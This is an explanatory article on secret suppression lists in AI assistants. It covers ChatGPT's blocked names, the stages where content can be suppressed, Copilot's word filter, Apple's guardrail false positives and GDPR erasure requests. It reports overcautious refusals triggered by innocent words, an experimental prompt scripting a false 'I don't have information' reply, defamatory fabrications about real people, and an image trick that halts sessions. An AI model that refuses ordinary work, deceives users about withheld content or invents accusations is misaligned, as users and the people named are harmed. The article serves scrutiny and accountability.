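# Accountability for secret suppression lists in AI assistants

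## What suppression lists are and the names ChatGPT would not say

A suppression list is a set of people, topics or sources that a company has deliberately barred its AI assistant from mentioning, discussing or using. An AI assistant is a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast amount of text and writes an answer piece by piece, choosing a likely continuation each time. The company adds standing instructions, web search, and filters that check the text before it reaches the user. Companies seldom publish suppression lists or tell users when one has affected an answer. The practice became widely known in late 2024, when people found six personal names that made ChatGPT stop mid-sentence.

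### Six names

"David Mayer" was the first of the names to draw attention. Reddit users were asking about it by 26 November 2024, and newspapers were too within about a week. When anyone typed "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT started an answer, stopped partway, deleted the text already on the screen and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). In the tests reported in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in the prompt. Even asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" backwards triggered the error.

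Users compared results online and found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, an Australian mayor; Jonathan Turley, a George Washington University law professor and Fox News contributor; Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance; David Faber, an anchor at the business channel CNBC; and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to an output filter, software outside the language model that checks its text and cuts it off. It reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, the channel through which outside developers use its models. The filter seems to have matched exact spellings rather than identifying people. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, a contributor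 asked about Akhmed Chatayev, a militant who had used "David Mayer" as an alias. ChatGPT wrote about Chatayev freely and broke off only on reaching the aliases. One reader of Turley's blog reported that asking "Who is Prof Turley?" produced a full biography with the first name misspelt "Jonathon", which a filter matching exact letters would let through.

A filter of this kind cannot distinguish between people named David Mayer. A block that hits someone other than its intended target, such as a namesake, is a false match, and a common name will produce many of them. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. The block also let strangers sabotage other people's sessions. The engineer Riley Goodside showed how by putting the name in barely legible type inside a picture of a math equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the name,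 and nothing showed the user why.

OpenAI explained little. *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that OpenAI spokesman Metin Parlak said the company did not comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT sometimes withholds details about people to protect their privacy. On 3 December the company told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". By then ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again but not the other five names, and OpenAI had admitted a mistake only for Mayer.

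Some reporters asked ChatGPT itself for an explanation. The Times received the reply "I'm not sure what happened there!" The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports an answer that listed privacy concerns, data biases and incomplete datasets. Neither reply is evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the relevant information, and nothing suggests that the model had access to the filter's contents.

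### Known or inferred

Benj Edwards of Ars Technica first ran into the error in mid-2023 while writing about Hood, who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements in ChatGPT's answers. His later article, headlined as an explanation of the blocks, traced the filter to that dispute and suggested that the other names were added after similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* responded that Edwards "falsely claims" to know the reason, and that his article held little beyond "the same speculation others have". Edwards wrote in the post's comments that the names are in a hard-coded filter that dates from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood. He said the filter exists to keep ChatGPT from making up information about people, and added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed the claims.

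Edwards's claim that the filter exists is well supported, because the behaviour points to one and OpenAI admitted to a tool that flags names. The early date is also supported, since Techdirt recalled a reader reporting the "Brian Hood" error about a month after Hood's threat. The settlement is less certain. Ars Technica reports that the case ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, but Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, say that Hood apparently dropped the suit in February 2024.

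Techdirt has the better case on why each name is there. The Ars Technica headline was unhedged, but the article said only that the Hood agreement was "possibly" the origin and that complaints were "likely" behind the rest. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence for any theory, because a company that declines to discuss individual cases won't correct the wrong ones. The same problem weakens an argument in the LessWrong thread that OpenAI had in effect confirmed an erasure request by admitting to the tool and then neither confirming nor denying the request. Even so, guesses were soon repeated as fact. TechSpot's summary of the story said that OpenAI had added a hard-coded filter on Hood's name as part of resolving the complaint.

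The complaint theory fits some names much better than others. Hood and Turley had both objected publicly to false accusations, and Scorza had posted about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Zittrain had made no such complaint and told the Times he did not know why his name broke the chatbot. Nobody has offered more than a guess about Faber. Ars Technica got no error when it tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation. Under another theory, OpenAI was blocking people whose work the Times cites in its copyright suit against the company. The suit cites work by Turley and Zittrain, but 404 Media tried the names of other writers cited there and got normal answers.

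It is also unknown which David Mayer the block referred to, if any. Online speculation settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, but he told the Guardian that he had made no request, and ChatGPT could say "David de Rothschild". The other candidate was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. In his last years, his payments were frozen and his travel was disrupted because his name matched Chatayev's alias on a watch list. OpenAI would not tell the Times whether there was a connection. Celia Lam, a media scholar interviewed by The Wall Street Journal, doubted that the block was intentional.

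The reported block on a seventh name, Alexander Hanff, comes closest to having a documented cause. Binns and Lilian Edwards recount that in 2023 Hanff asked OpenAI to erase his data after finding that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead. By their account, OpenAI responded with what Hanff reported to be a filter on his name.

An eighth name, that of the political cartoonist Ted Rall, surfaced in early 2025. Rall had written in The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about falsehoods that ChatGPT produced about him. In *I Have Been Un-personed by ChatGPT*, he reported that his name now triggered the familiar error and that OpenAI had not answered his questions. He guessed that a nervous executive was responsible. ChatGPT also named a children's author when he asked who wrote *Revenge of the Latchkey Kids*, which is his own book, and another cartoonist when he asked who won a journalism award that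 he had won. These may be ordinary errors, since ChatGPT had made up plenty about Rall before the block. But a filter that discards every answer containing a name will make such errors more visible, because it discards the correct answers.

In the latest published check, *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, from about April 2025, Rall still got the error. A reader who tried it then also got the error and, after typing in a different name, got a sentence describing Rall. The last report for the original names is earlier, from a reader commenting under Turley's column of 16 December 2024 who still could not get an answer about "Jonathan Turley". Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these names since, so it is unclear whether the blocks are still in place in late 2026.

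### Lists, policies and learned refusals

These names are like other suppression lists in that somebody decided to withhold something. "David Mayer" is a hard case for this definition because OpenAI called that block an error. But building a tool to keep certain names out of answers is a deliberate choice, even if the tool also blocks a name it should not have. Mayer is best understood as a mistaken entry on a deliberate list, where an entry is one person, topic or source that the list covers.

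Entries come in three kinds:

- People: the assistant may not name or describe someone, as with the names above.
- Topics: the assistant may not discuss a subject, such as a historical event or a political controversy.
- Sources: the assistant may not draw on or cite a particular publication or website.

Companies do not show their suppression lists, but a research paper gives an idea of what one could look like. *Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in making models withhold knowledge. It includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, with a "blacklist" of famous people. Each line gives a name, a role and some aliases or keywords, such as Warren Buffett, investor, "Oracle of Omaha". If there is a match, the model must stop and answer, "I don't have information about that person." The prompt was written for an experiment, not a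 deployed product. The scripted reply is false, and a user who received it would have no reason to suspect a list, whereas ChatGPT's error message was conspicuous enough to make people investigate.

A published policy, by contrast, states a general rule that anyone can read and object to. OpenAI's Model Spec is a behaviour specification, a document in which a company sets out how its model should behave and what it should refuse. heise's *Model Specs* notes that it still rules out detailed bomb-making instructions and contributing to violations of privacy. Nobody has to type in names to discover these rules. However, a public rule about privacy may lead to an unpublished list of the people it protects.

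The remaining possibility is that nobody ordered the refusal. A learned refusal comes from a model's training and can arise by accident. In early 2023, a widely shared post showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem in praise of Donald Trump while writing one for Joe Biden. *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT* concluded that it was impossible to say whether OpenAI was suppressing a point of view, and pointed to training on the open internet as a more likely source of political slant in chatbots. Refusals can also look suspicious by chance alone. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a study by OpenAI's researchers, compared answers to the same requests from users with different names and found many cases where the chatbot happened to refuse one user and not another.

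A company can also enforce a list through training. *Learning to Refuse* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model to refuse questions about chosen individuals, using dozens of template replies such as "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to discuss" followed by the person's name. If a company did this on purpose, the result would be both a learned refusal and a suppression list. The distinction therefore depends on whether someone ordered the refusal, which is rarely clear from a single case. For example, *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors’ styles* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had been declining to imitate well-known writers, living and dead. A general rule against imitation, a list of authors or a habit from training could each produce that behaviour.

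### Five questions of accountability

The Times asked who, or what, was deciding which names to block, and who was responsible for the mistakes. Those questions can be made more specific, and they apply to any suppression list, whether its entries are people, topics or sources:

1. Who decides what goes on the list?
2. By what rule?
3. Whom does the company tell: the person or publisher concerned, the requester (whoever asked for the entry), the user whose answer has changed?
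4. Who can appeal?
5. Who outside the company can check?

Nearly all of these questions remain unanswered for the 2024 names. OpenAI mentioned a tool but no person or team responsible for it, and gave privacy as a general reason without stating a rule. Users got an error message with no explanation. Turley (2024) wrote in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people looking him up had been getting the error for more than a year and that the company had never contacted him. Rall wrote to OpenAI and got no reply. The only outside check came from people typing in names to see what would happen.

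OpenAI now has a written policy that does better on some counts. Under *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page in use in mid-2026, people can ask the company to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI decides case by case and lists nine factors it may weigh, including the person's role in public life, the age of the information and the public interest in it. No single factor is decisive, so although the rule is public, its results are hard to predict. The page describes correspondence with the requester but includes no provision for telling users that something is missing and why. Someone dissatisfied with OpenAI's handling of a request can complain to a data protection authority, so at least one outside body can become involved. But such a complaint has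 to follow a request, and Zittrain had never made one.

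## Where in an assistant suppression happens

A company that runs an AI assistant has at least seven chances to keep a fact, such as a local politician's old fraud conviction, out of an answer. Three come during training, often months before the user asks, and the others come in the seconds between question and answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) divides censorship methods the same way. During training, a company can filter the training text or teach the model to refuse, and during use it can add restrictive instructions or an external guard system.

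The table lists the stages in the order a question passes through them, except that filters can act on both the question and the answer. The last column is partly guesswork, because companies rarely publish who holds these powers.

| Point | What goes in | What the user sees | Trace left | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data selection | Web pages, books and other text | A vague or wrong answer, or "I don't know" | Filter code, and the discarded text if the company kept it | The data team, at the next full training run |
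| Training to refuse | Example requests with approved answers, and ratings | A polite refusal or a hedged answer | Training examples and rating guidelines | The training team and whoever writes the guidelines |
| Unlearning | A finished model and a set of text to forget | Apparent ignorance | The set of text, and remnants in the model | The training team |
| Switching | The question and a score or category for it | An answer from another model, or no AI answer | A routing log | The product team |
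| System prompt | The company's instructions plus the question | A refusal or a change of subject | Old versions of the prompt | Anyone with permission to edit it |
| Source exclusion | Web search results or files | A normal answer with some sources missing | The exclusion list and search logs | The search team, or a business customer's administrator |
| Input and output filters | The question, then the draft answer | An error, a stock message or nothing | A log entry, if the company keeps logs | Safety, legal or engineering staff |

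### Before anyone asks

Suppression can happen as early as the selection of training data. Developers collect text from hundreds of millions of web pages and use programs to filter out what they don't want. If those programs remove every article about a local politician's conviction, the model will have no information about it. Users can't distinguish this from an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge, since most local politicians barely appear in the training data anyway.

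*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such process, intended to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then checked every training document against the resulting list. The program kept documents with fewer than two listed terms, which made up over 90% of the total. In the strict version, it deleted the rest. In the milder version, a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept those it scored as harmless. The list alone removed 9.36% of documents at that stage, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%, because the classifier scored nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

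Such mistakes affect some groups more than others. The builders of C4, a collection of web text used to train the T5 language model, dropped every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without that step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The list had removed about 30 million documents, including 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the excluded documents they sampled were in groups with largely sexual content, and the rest included medical, scientific and legal text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build training data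 at all.

Dodge and colleagues could make this comparison because C4's creators had published the scripts for recreating the dataset. Most developers of commercial assistants don't publish such scripts, so the evidence stays inside the company. Even if the company finds a mistake, correcting it is expensive because the model has to be retrained with the missing text.

Data selection is also less effective in an assistant with web search. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was provided with the question, for example by a search tool. If our politician's conviction is still in an online newspaper, the assistant may find it anyway.

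After the main training, developers train the model further on example conversations, some of which teach it to decline. The examples could cover named people, as in the *Learning to Refuse* experiment, or broad categories such as criminal accusations. When this training fails, it is usually because the model learns the wrong cue. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, define refusal triggers as the bits of language in the training examples that bring on a refusal. Some are innocent phrases that happen to appear in harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

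*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a test of how narrow the cue can be. The researchers took 256 harmful requests and trained a separate version of the model for each of five common words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". The training answers for each version explicitly stated a refusal only when the request contained that version's word, as about 51 requests did. The other answers gave only the reasons for declining. The researchers then asked each version 250 harmless questions that sounded harmful, 50 for each word. Each version complied less often with questions containing its own word and behaved much as before on the rest. About 51 examples were therefore enough to turn an ordinary word into something like an entry on a suppression list. A refusal learned this way leaves no list to inspect, which is why Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden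 Topics in Language Models*, treat finding such topics as a research problem.

Training can also change an answer without producing a refusal. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models asked about contested books mostly adjusted their warnings and hedges, and that how the question was framed made a large difference. A user asking about the politician might be told of the conviction with so many caveats that it sounds like a rumour.

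The people who shape this behaviour may not work for the company whose name is on the product. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* describes a team of about 200 people in Barcelona, run by the contractor Transperfect, that follows Apple's guidelines for its models. Politico had reported that a March 2025 revision of the guidelines looked like an attempt to please President Trump. Apple called claims of a policy shift "completely false". Transperfect said the guidelines can change as often as 70 times a year, which would make them hard for outsiders to track.

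Companies use unlearning when a model has already learned something they want to remove. The clean method is to retrain the model from scratch without the text, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls this infeasible for large models. Developers instead adjust the trained model so that it does badly on the chosen text but keeps its other abilities. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) measures success by how closely the model behaves as if it had never trained on that text.

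This is hard to achieve and hard to verify. A model that no longer produces the original sentence may still produce the same fact in a paraphrase. *REMIND* (2025) criticises tests that look at one input at a time, because they can miss what remains in similar wording. The auditing paper likewise found substantial residual knowledge in models that passed the standard tests. Further training can bring the knowledge back quickly, according to *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which instead suppressed medical knowledge while the model was first learning. In a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), recovering that knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering the data alone. The paper is concerned with models that anyone can download and retrain. Users of a hosted assistant can't retrain it, but the result still gives them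 a reason to ask which method a company used when it says it has "removed" their data from a model.

### When the question arrives

After the user submits a question, the product selects which model will answer, if any. A company may run several models that differ in cost and caution. It could send questions about criminal records to the most cautious one, or a search engine could omit its AI summary for such questions and show only links. Unless the page names the model or explains the missing summary, the user can't tell that anything changed.

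Assistants can send requests to different models for ordinary reasons, as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, does. Customers can connect Copilot's chat feature to a model of their choice, but GitHub's *Application card* for the chat feature says that some actions may still go to GitHub's built-in models. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions (the code that Copilot proposes as a programmer types) says that the company tests candidate models on selected groups of users. Neither practice is suppression, and GitHub discloses both in general terms. But two people can type the same thing on the same day and reach different models, so a difference between their answers is poor evidence of a suppression list.

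Sometimes no model receives the question. *Copilot Internals*, a programmer's account of taking apart version 1.57 of the Copilot extension, describes a small formula that scored each moment of typing on 11 features, including the programming language and the last character typed. If the score fell below a default threshold of 15%, the extension sent nothing. The formula seems to have been meant to avoid pointless suggestions, but a user would not be able to tell a low score from a forbidden topic, because in both cases nothing appears on the screen.

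When a request goes to a model, the product adds the system prompt. This can hold an explicit list, like the "blacklist" in the *Cortex* experiment, or a general rule. GitHub's card for inline suggestions mentions a "mandated refusal response" for requests that may breach its content policies, but it doesn't include the prompt. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it a tempting place for a hurried fix. Such a fix is unreliable because the model interprets the instruction each time. A line about one politician might make the model evasive about the politician's party, or have no effect in a long conversation. The company's file history may be the only record of who added the line and when.

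An assistant with web search then looks for pages to base its answer on. Microsoft calls this grounding and says that its consumer Copilot centres answers on high-ranking search results. A company can exclude sources at this step, either with a list of sites that the search tool skips or with an instruction to the model. xAI's Grok, for example, had an instruction to ignore certain critics of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. To hide the politician's trial, a company would only need to exclude the one newspaper that covered it. The assistant would find the official biography and a few press releases, and write a fluent answer with working citations. Users are probably less likely to notice this than any other method described here. However, excluding a whole site over one article also removes everything else the site has published.

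Exclusion lists don't have to be secret. GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that two more versions of Copilot now apply exclusion lists that a customer's administrators write to protect sensitive code. The customer knows what is on the list because its administrators wrote it, though other employees may not know why Copilot ignores a file.

### Filters at either end

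Besides an output filter, a company can use an input filter, which checks the question before the model gets it. The simplest filters look for listed words. Others use a classifier, as Microsoft does for both user messages and Copilot's replies. A third kind uses a second language model with written instructions. In 2024 Willison, a software developer and blogger, published an example from Apple, apparently for an image generator. The prompt told a model to label each request "Safe" or "Unsafe" and to name any of 12 categories that the request violated, including drugs, hate, "Offensive words" and weapons.

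Filters often belong to the company that hosts a model rather than the one that built it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested how hosted models judge social media posts, and content filters at providers including Microsoft Azure and Google flagged some of the posts. The study counted each flagged post as if the model itself had judged it harmful. GitHub's card for the chat feature warns that GitHub may filter responses even when the customer supplies its own model. A user who blames the model's developer for a missing answer could therefore be blaming the wrong company.

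*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, such as an error code, from soft censorship, such as an evasive reply. The same service can produce both. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek returned an error code when the researchers wrote to it in Chinese. The paper also warns against reading every refusal as a judgement about content, since 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in the first round of tests cited the length of the text.

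An error at least shows the user that something happened, but often little else. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) reported that the most upvoted open complaint on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio, its programming software, was about Copilot responses blocked on "Responsible AI" grounds. The error messages didn't identify what in the conversation had triggered the block.

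### Copilot's 1,170 words

Copilot launched in 2021 with a word filter whose contents outsiders recovered. According to NYU's *Banned*, the filter listed 1,170 words, and Copilot would neither respond to input containing one nor show output containing one. Many were offensive terms, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A programmer labelling a map or sorting election results could easily have typed one of these words, and would have seen only that Copilot made no suggestion.

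GitHub stored the list as 1,170 hashes. A hash function turns any piece of text into a code, usually of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can read the text just by looking at the code. The software can therefore check a word the programmer has typed by hashing it and looking for the result among the stored codes, without storing the list in readable form. Hashing didn't keep the words secret from Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at NYU, who identified the list in Copilot's software.

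Dolan-Gavitt called the filter "not a very sophisticated approach" and thought that some entries had more to do with avoiding embarrassment than with protecting users. That is an outsider's reading, but the political words support it, since a word like "liberal" offends few people but the text an AI writes after it might.

It is unclear what happened to the list. *Copilot Internals* describes two checks that version 1.57 made before showing a suggestion, one for repetitive text and one for text the user had already typed, but doesn't mention a word list. The list may still have existed, because the author was answering other questions and the filtering could have moved to GitHub's servers. If users are right, some kind of word block remained after the launch version. In the GitHub forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a programmer reported that suggestions stopped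 in files containing "gender" or "sex" and called the behaviour "unexpected and undocumented". Another commenter, in the fashion industry, needed both age and gender as routine data. People on other forums disagreed about whether the problem persisted, perhaps because some were using chat and others inline suggestions.

The published code doesn't show what happened to the 1,170 entries either. Microsoft released the code of the chat extension in June 2025, but Willison (2025) noted in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat* that the extension for inline suggestions was still closed. GitHub says in its current card for inline suggestions that "content filters" block harmful or offensive content and insecure code, but it doesn't list any words or say whether a list exists. GitHub may have deleted the entries, replaced them with a classifier or kept some of them on a server, and a user in 2026 has no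 way to find out which.

### The snooker player

In 2026, a developer building a snooker app reported that Apple's software blocked questions about Judd Trump, a professional snooker player. The app uses a language model that runs on the user's device, and Apple filters the model's input and output with what it calls a guardrail. The developer's post on Apple's forum, *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, concerns test versions of iOS 27 and Apple's other software.

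The failing question was "Tell me about Judd Trump". The model didn't need to remember anything about the player, because the app could fetch a verified name, nationality and date of birth from the developer's server. With Apple's default settings the request failed, and the software classed the input or output as potentially sensitive or unsafe. With Apple's more permissive setting for plain text, the model gave a factual answer, which is good evidence that the guardrail was responsible and not the model. But the app needed structured output to fill in a player card, and Apple applies the default guardrail to structured output whichever setting the developer chooses. The developer had also told the model to treat the names only as "sporting entities", but the request was still blocked, which is unsurprising if the filter sits outside the model and isn't affected by the system prompt.

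The guardrail may have reacted to the surname the player shares with the US president, but the post's only evidence for this is the name itself. Nothing connects the block to the rating guidelines that Politico wrote about. If the name did trigger the block, there are two possible explanations, and both would produce the same error message. Apple may have put "Trump" on a list, which would make the player a false match. Or a classifier trained on political text may have learned to treat the name as a warning sign without anyone choosing it.

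Other developers' reports show that whether a refusal produces a guardrail error depends on which layer blocks the request. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple support engineer explained that this error code means a guardrail violation. In *Foundation Models*, a developer described refusals of health-related prompts in the iOS 27 beta that came from the model itself and carried no guardrail error. *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* includes a complaint that topics which worked in version 26.3 met blanket rejections after the next update. An Apple reply in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* asks developers to send in prompts that wrongly set off the guardrails and says that work on false refusals is under way. That route is for programmers, and a snooker fan using the finished app would see only that it could discuss other players and not this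 one.

### One name, 500 people

A word filter that blocks a name affects everyone who has that name. ChatGPT's name filter seems to have used a plain string match. If 500 people share a name and one of them asked for the block, this method wrongly blocks the other 499 as well.

This assumes that users ask about all 500 people equally often. More generally, the share of correct blocks is the number of questions about the requester divided by the number of questions about anyone with the name. If half of those questions were about a well-known requester, half of the blocks would be correct, but the assistant would still leave the other 499 people out of its answers. If the requester is a private person who shares a name with a famous footballer, nearly all of the blocked answers will be about the footballer.

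The alternative is a filter that tries to work out from context which person a question is about, perhaps by comparing the conversation with the target's occupation, employer and home town. If users asked 10,000 questions, 20 about each of the 500 people, such a filter might catch 90% of the questions about the target and wrongly block 1% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they are reasonably favorable to the filter.

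| | String match | Context filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct blocks | 20 | 18 |
| False matches | 9,980 | about 100 |
| Questions about the target that get through | 0 | 2 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.2% | about 15% |

The context filter removes 99% of the false matches, which greatly helps the namesakes, but most of its blocks are still wrong because there are so many more questions about other people than about the target. For even half of its blocks to be correct, it would have to wrongly block fewer than 2 in every 1,000 questions about the namesakes. A company could save computing time by running the string match first and the context filter only on the hits, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with training documents, but this would not change the share of blocks that are wrong.

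A string match affects everyone who shares the target's name equally, while a context filter will tend to make mistakes about people who resemble the target, such as another accountant in the same city. It may also miss the target after a change of job. The question "Who is David Mayer?" gives the filter no context, so it would have to wait for the draft answer, in which a language model can mix up several people of the same name in one paragraph.

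A context filter's mistakes are also harder to demonstrate than a name filter's. Anyone could show that ChatGPT stopped at "David Mayer" by typing the name again, but a context filter might block one wording of a question and allow the next. To recognise the right person, the company also has to keep a profile of someone who may have asked it to hold less information about them.

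## Entries that begin with a person's request

People ask AI companies to leave them out of answers because an assistant has produced false statements about them, revealed private details or imitated their face or voice. OpenAI has confirmed that such requests can lead to entries on a suppression list. Four Canadian privacy regulators investigated the company for three years, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) describes a "blocklist" of personal information that OpenAI keeps out of ChatGPT's answers. This is much better evidence than the error messages from which people had to infer a list in 2024. But the overview includes no names, so people still mostly have to infer the reasons for the known blocks.

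### The complaints behind the names

Brian Hood had the clearest grievance. He became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, in November 2022, and members of the public told him that ChatGPT was naming him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal (Reuters, *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content*, 2023). *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reported that in ChatGPT's version, Hood had pleaded guilty and gone to prison. Hood had worked at the company involved, but his lawyers said he had reported the bribes himself (Fortune, 2023).

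Hood threatened to sue in April 2023, and the first report that his name caused an error came about a month later. This timing is good circumstantial evidence of a link. The claim that a settlement produced the block looks weaker. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood said that continuing would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and that "cost was a huge factor". If OpenAI had settled in April 2023, he would have had no case left to drop. The company may have added the filter on its own initiative.

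ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about Jonathan Turley and cited a Washington Post article that didn't exist. He objected publicly but never threatened to sue, according to TechSpot. If his objection led to the block on his name, OpenAI can create an entry without anyone requesting it, perhaps because an employee saw the news coverage.

Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had made his erasure request public. ZME Science suggested the request might explain the block on his name but called the theory "far from confirmed", partly because many other people had presumably made requests too. The Canadian findings partly weaken that objection. OpenAI grants requests only when it can verify them, and a block on a little-known person could go unnoticed because few people type the name. But without OpenAI's reply to Scorza, the link remains an inference. Among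 the people with known blocks, only Alexander Hanff has described such a reply.

### What European law lets people demand

Scorza's request relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers information relating to an identifiable living person and requires companies to keep that information accurate. Someone who wants a change first writes to the company, which normally has a month to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they can complain to their national data protection authority, which may have to pass the case to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU office (Ireland, for OpenAI).

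| Right under the GDPR | What a person can demand | What OpenAI has told regulators it does |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of their data | Searches training data for verified identifiers, such as an email address |
| Correction (Article 16) | Accurate data in place of inaccurate data | Tries to fix the answer, and adds the person's data to the blocklist if it can't |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, if one of several grounds applies | Adds the data to the blocklist and filters it out of future training |
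| Objection (Article 21) | An end to the use of their data, unless the company has overriding reasons | Filters the data out of future training |

The last column combines OpenAI's answers to the Irish and Canadian regulators, and the Canadian answers concern similar rights under different laws. The European rights have limits. For example, a company can refuse erasure where it needs the data for free expression.

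A language model has no separate record for each person, so no one can simply find a wrong date of birth and replace it, as they could in an ordinary database. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners that training repeatedly adjusts a model's billions of parameters and that the model stores no copies of the text it learned from. It also said that making a model forget one person's information is "not currently feasible". Researchers have methods for this, but they often leave some of the knowledge behind, as the previous section explained.

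A false accusation may have no source text to remove. A model that associates Hood's name with bribery and trials can combine them into a false story that he went to prison, even if nobody has written that he did. Removing the articles about Hood from its training data would also remove the evidence that he was the whistleblower.

The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) shows how little a request can achieve. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models, and then complained to the Dutch authority, which passed the case to the Irish commission. OpenAI replied in late 2024 that its training data isn't indexed by person as a search engine's might be, and that it had searched for the person's email address and found nothing. That search did little to show whether the data included the person's name, which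 could appear on pages without the address, and OpenAI acknowledged that such a search would miss information. When the complainant objected to the use of their data, the company promised to filter verified data out of future training. The complainant had earlier been dissatisfied but didn't reply to the commission's last message, so the commission treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case almost two years after the original request.

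Blocking a name takes far less work than any of this. A company can add the name to a filter in minutes, and the filter works with every model the company runs behind it. Techdirt called hard-coded names possibly "the least costly way" to avoid nuisance legal threats, and OpenAI's procedure for corrections falls back on the blocklist when a proper fix is too difficult.

A requester must first prove that the information is about them and nobody else. If their name is common and no other identifier, such as a phone number, links them to the information, OpenAI will tell them only whether the name appears in its training data. The Canadian regulators found that this left gaps. The rule protects namesakes, but a John Smith whom ChatGPT accuses of fraud may have no remedy. The rule also makes the block on "David Mayer" harder to explain as a granted request, since a request involving such a common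 name should have failed the test. That fits OpenAI's statement that the block was a mistake.

### noyb's challenge to blocking

The privacy group noyb argues that a block doesn't satisfy the GDPR even when it works. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date but offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts, such as the person's name.

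noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself and received a story in which he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and gone to prison for 21 years. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that the story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI added web search for questions about people, but noyb argues that the false information may remain in the model and that the GDPR applies to internal data too. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and to consider a fine.

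Both complaints have moved slowly. According to noyb's log of the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried conciliation, then concluded in September 2024 that the case was not its alone to decide. The Irish commission sent the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and the case was still pending late that year. It had also taken over the Holmen case by June 2025, and noyb still listed that case as pending 20 months after filing, in about November 2026.

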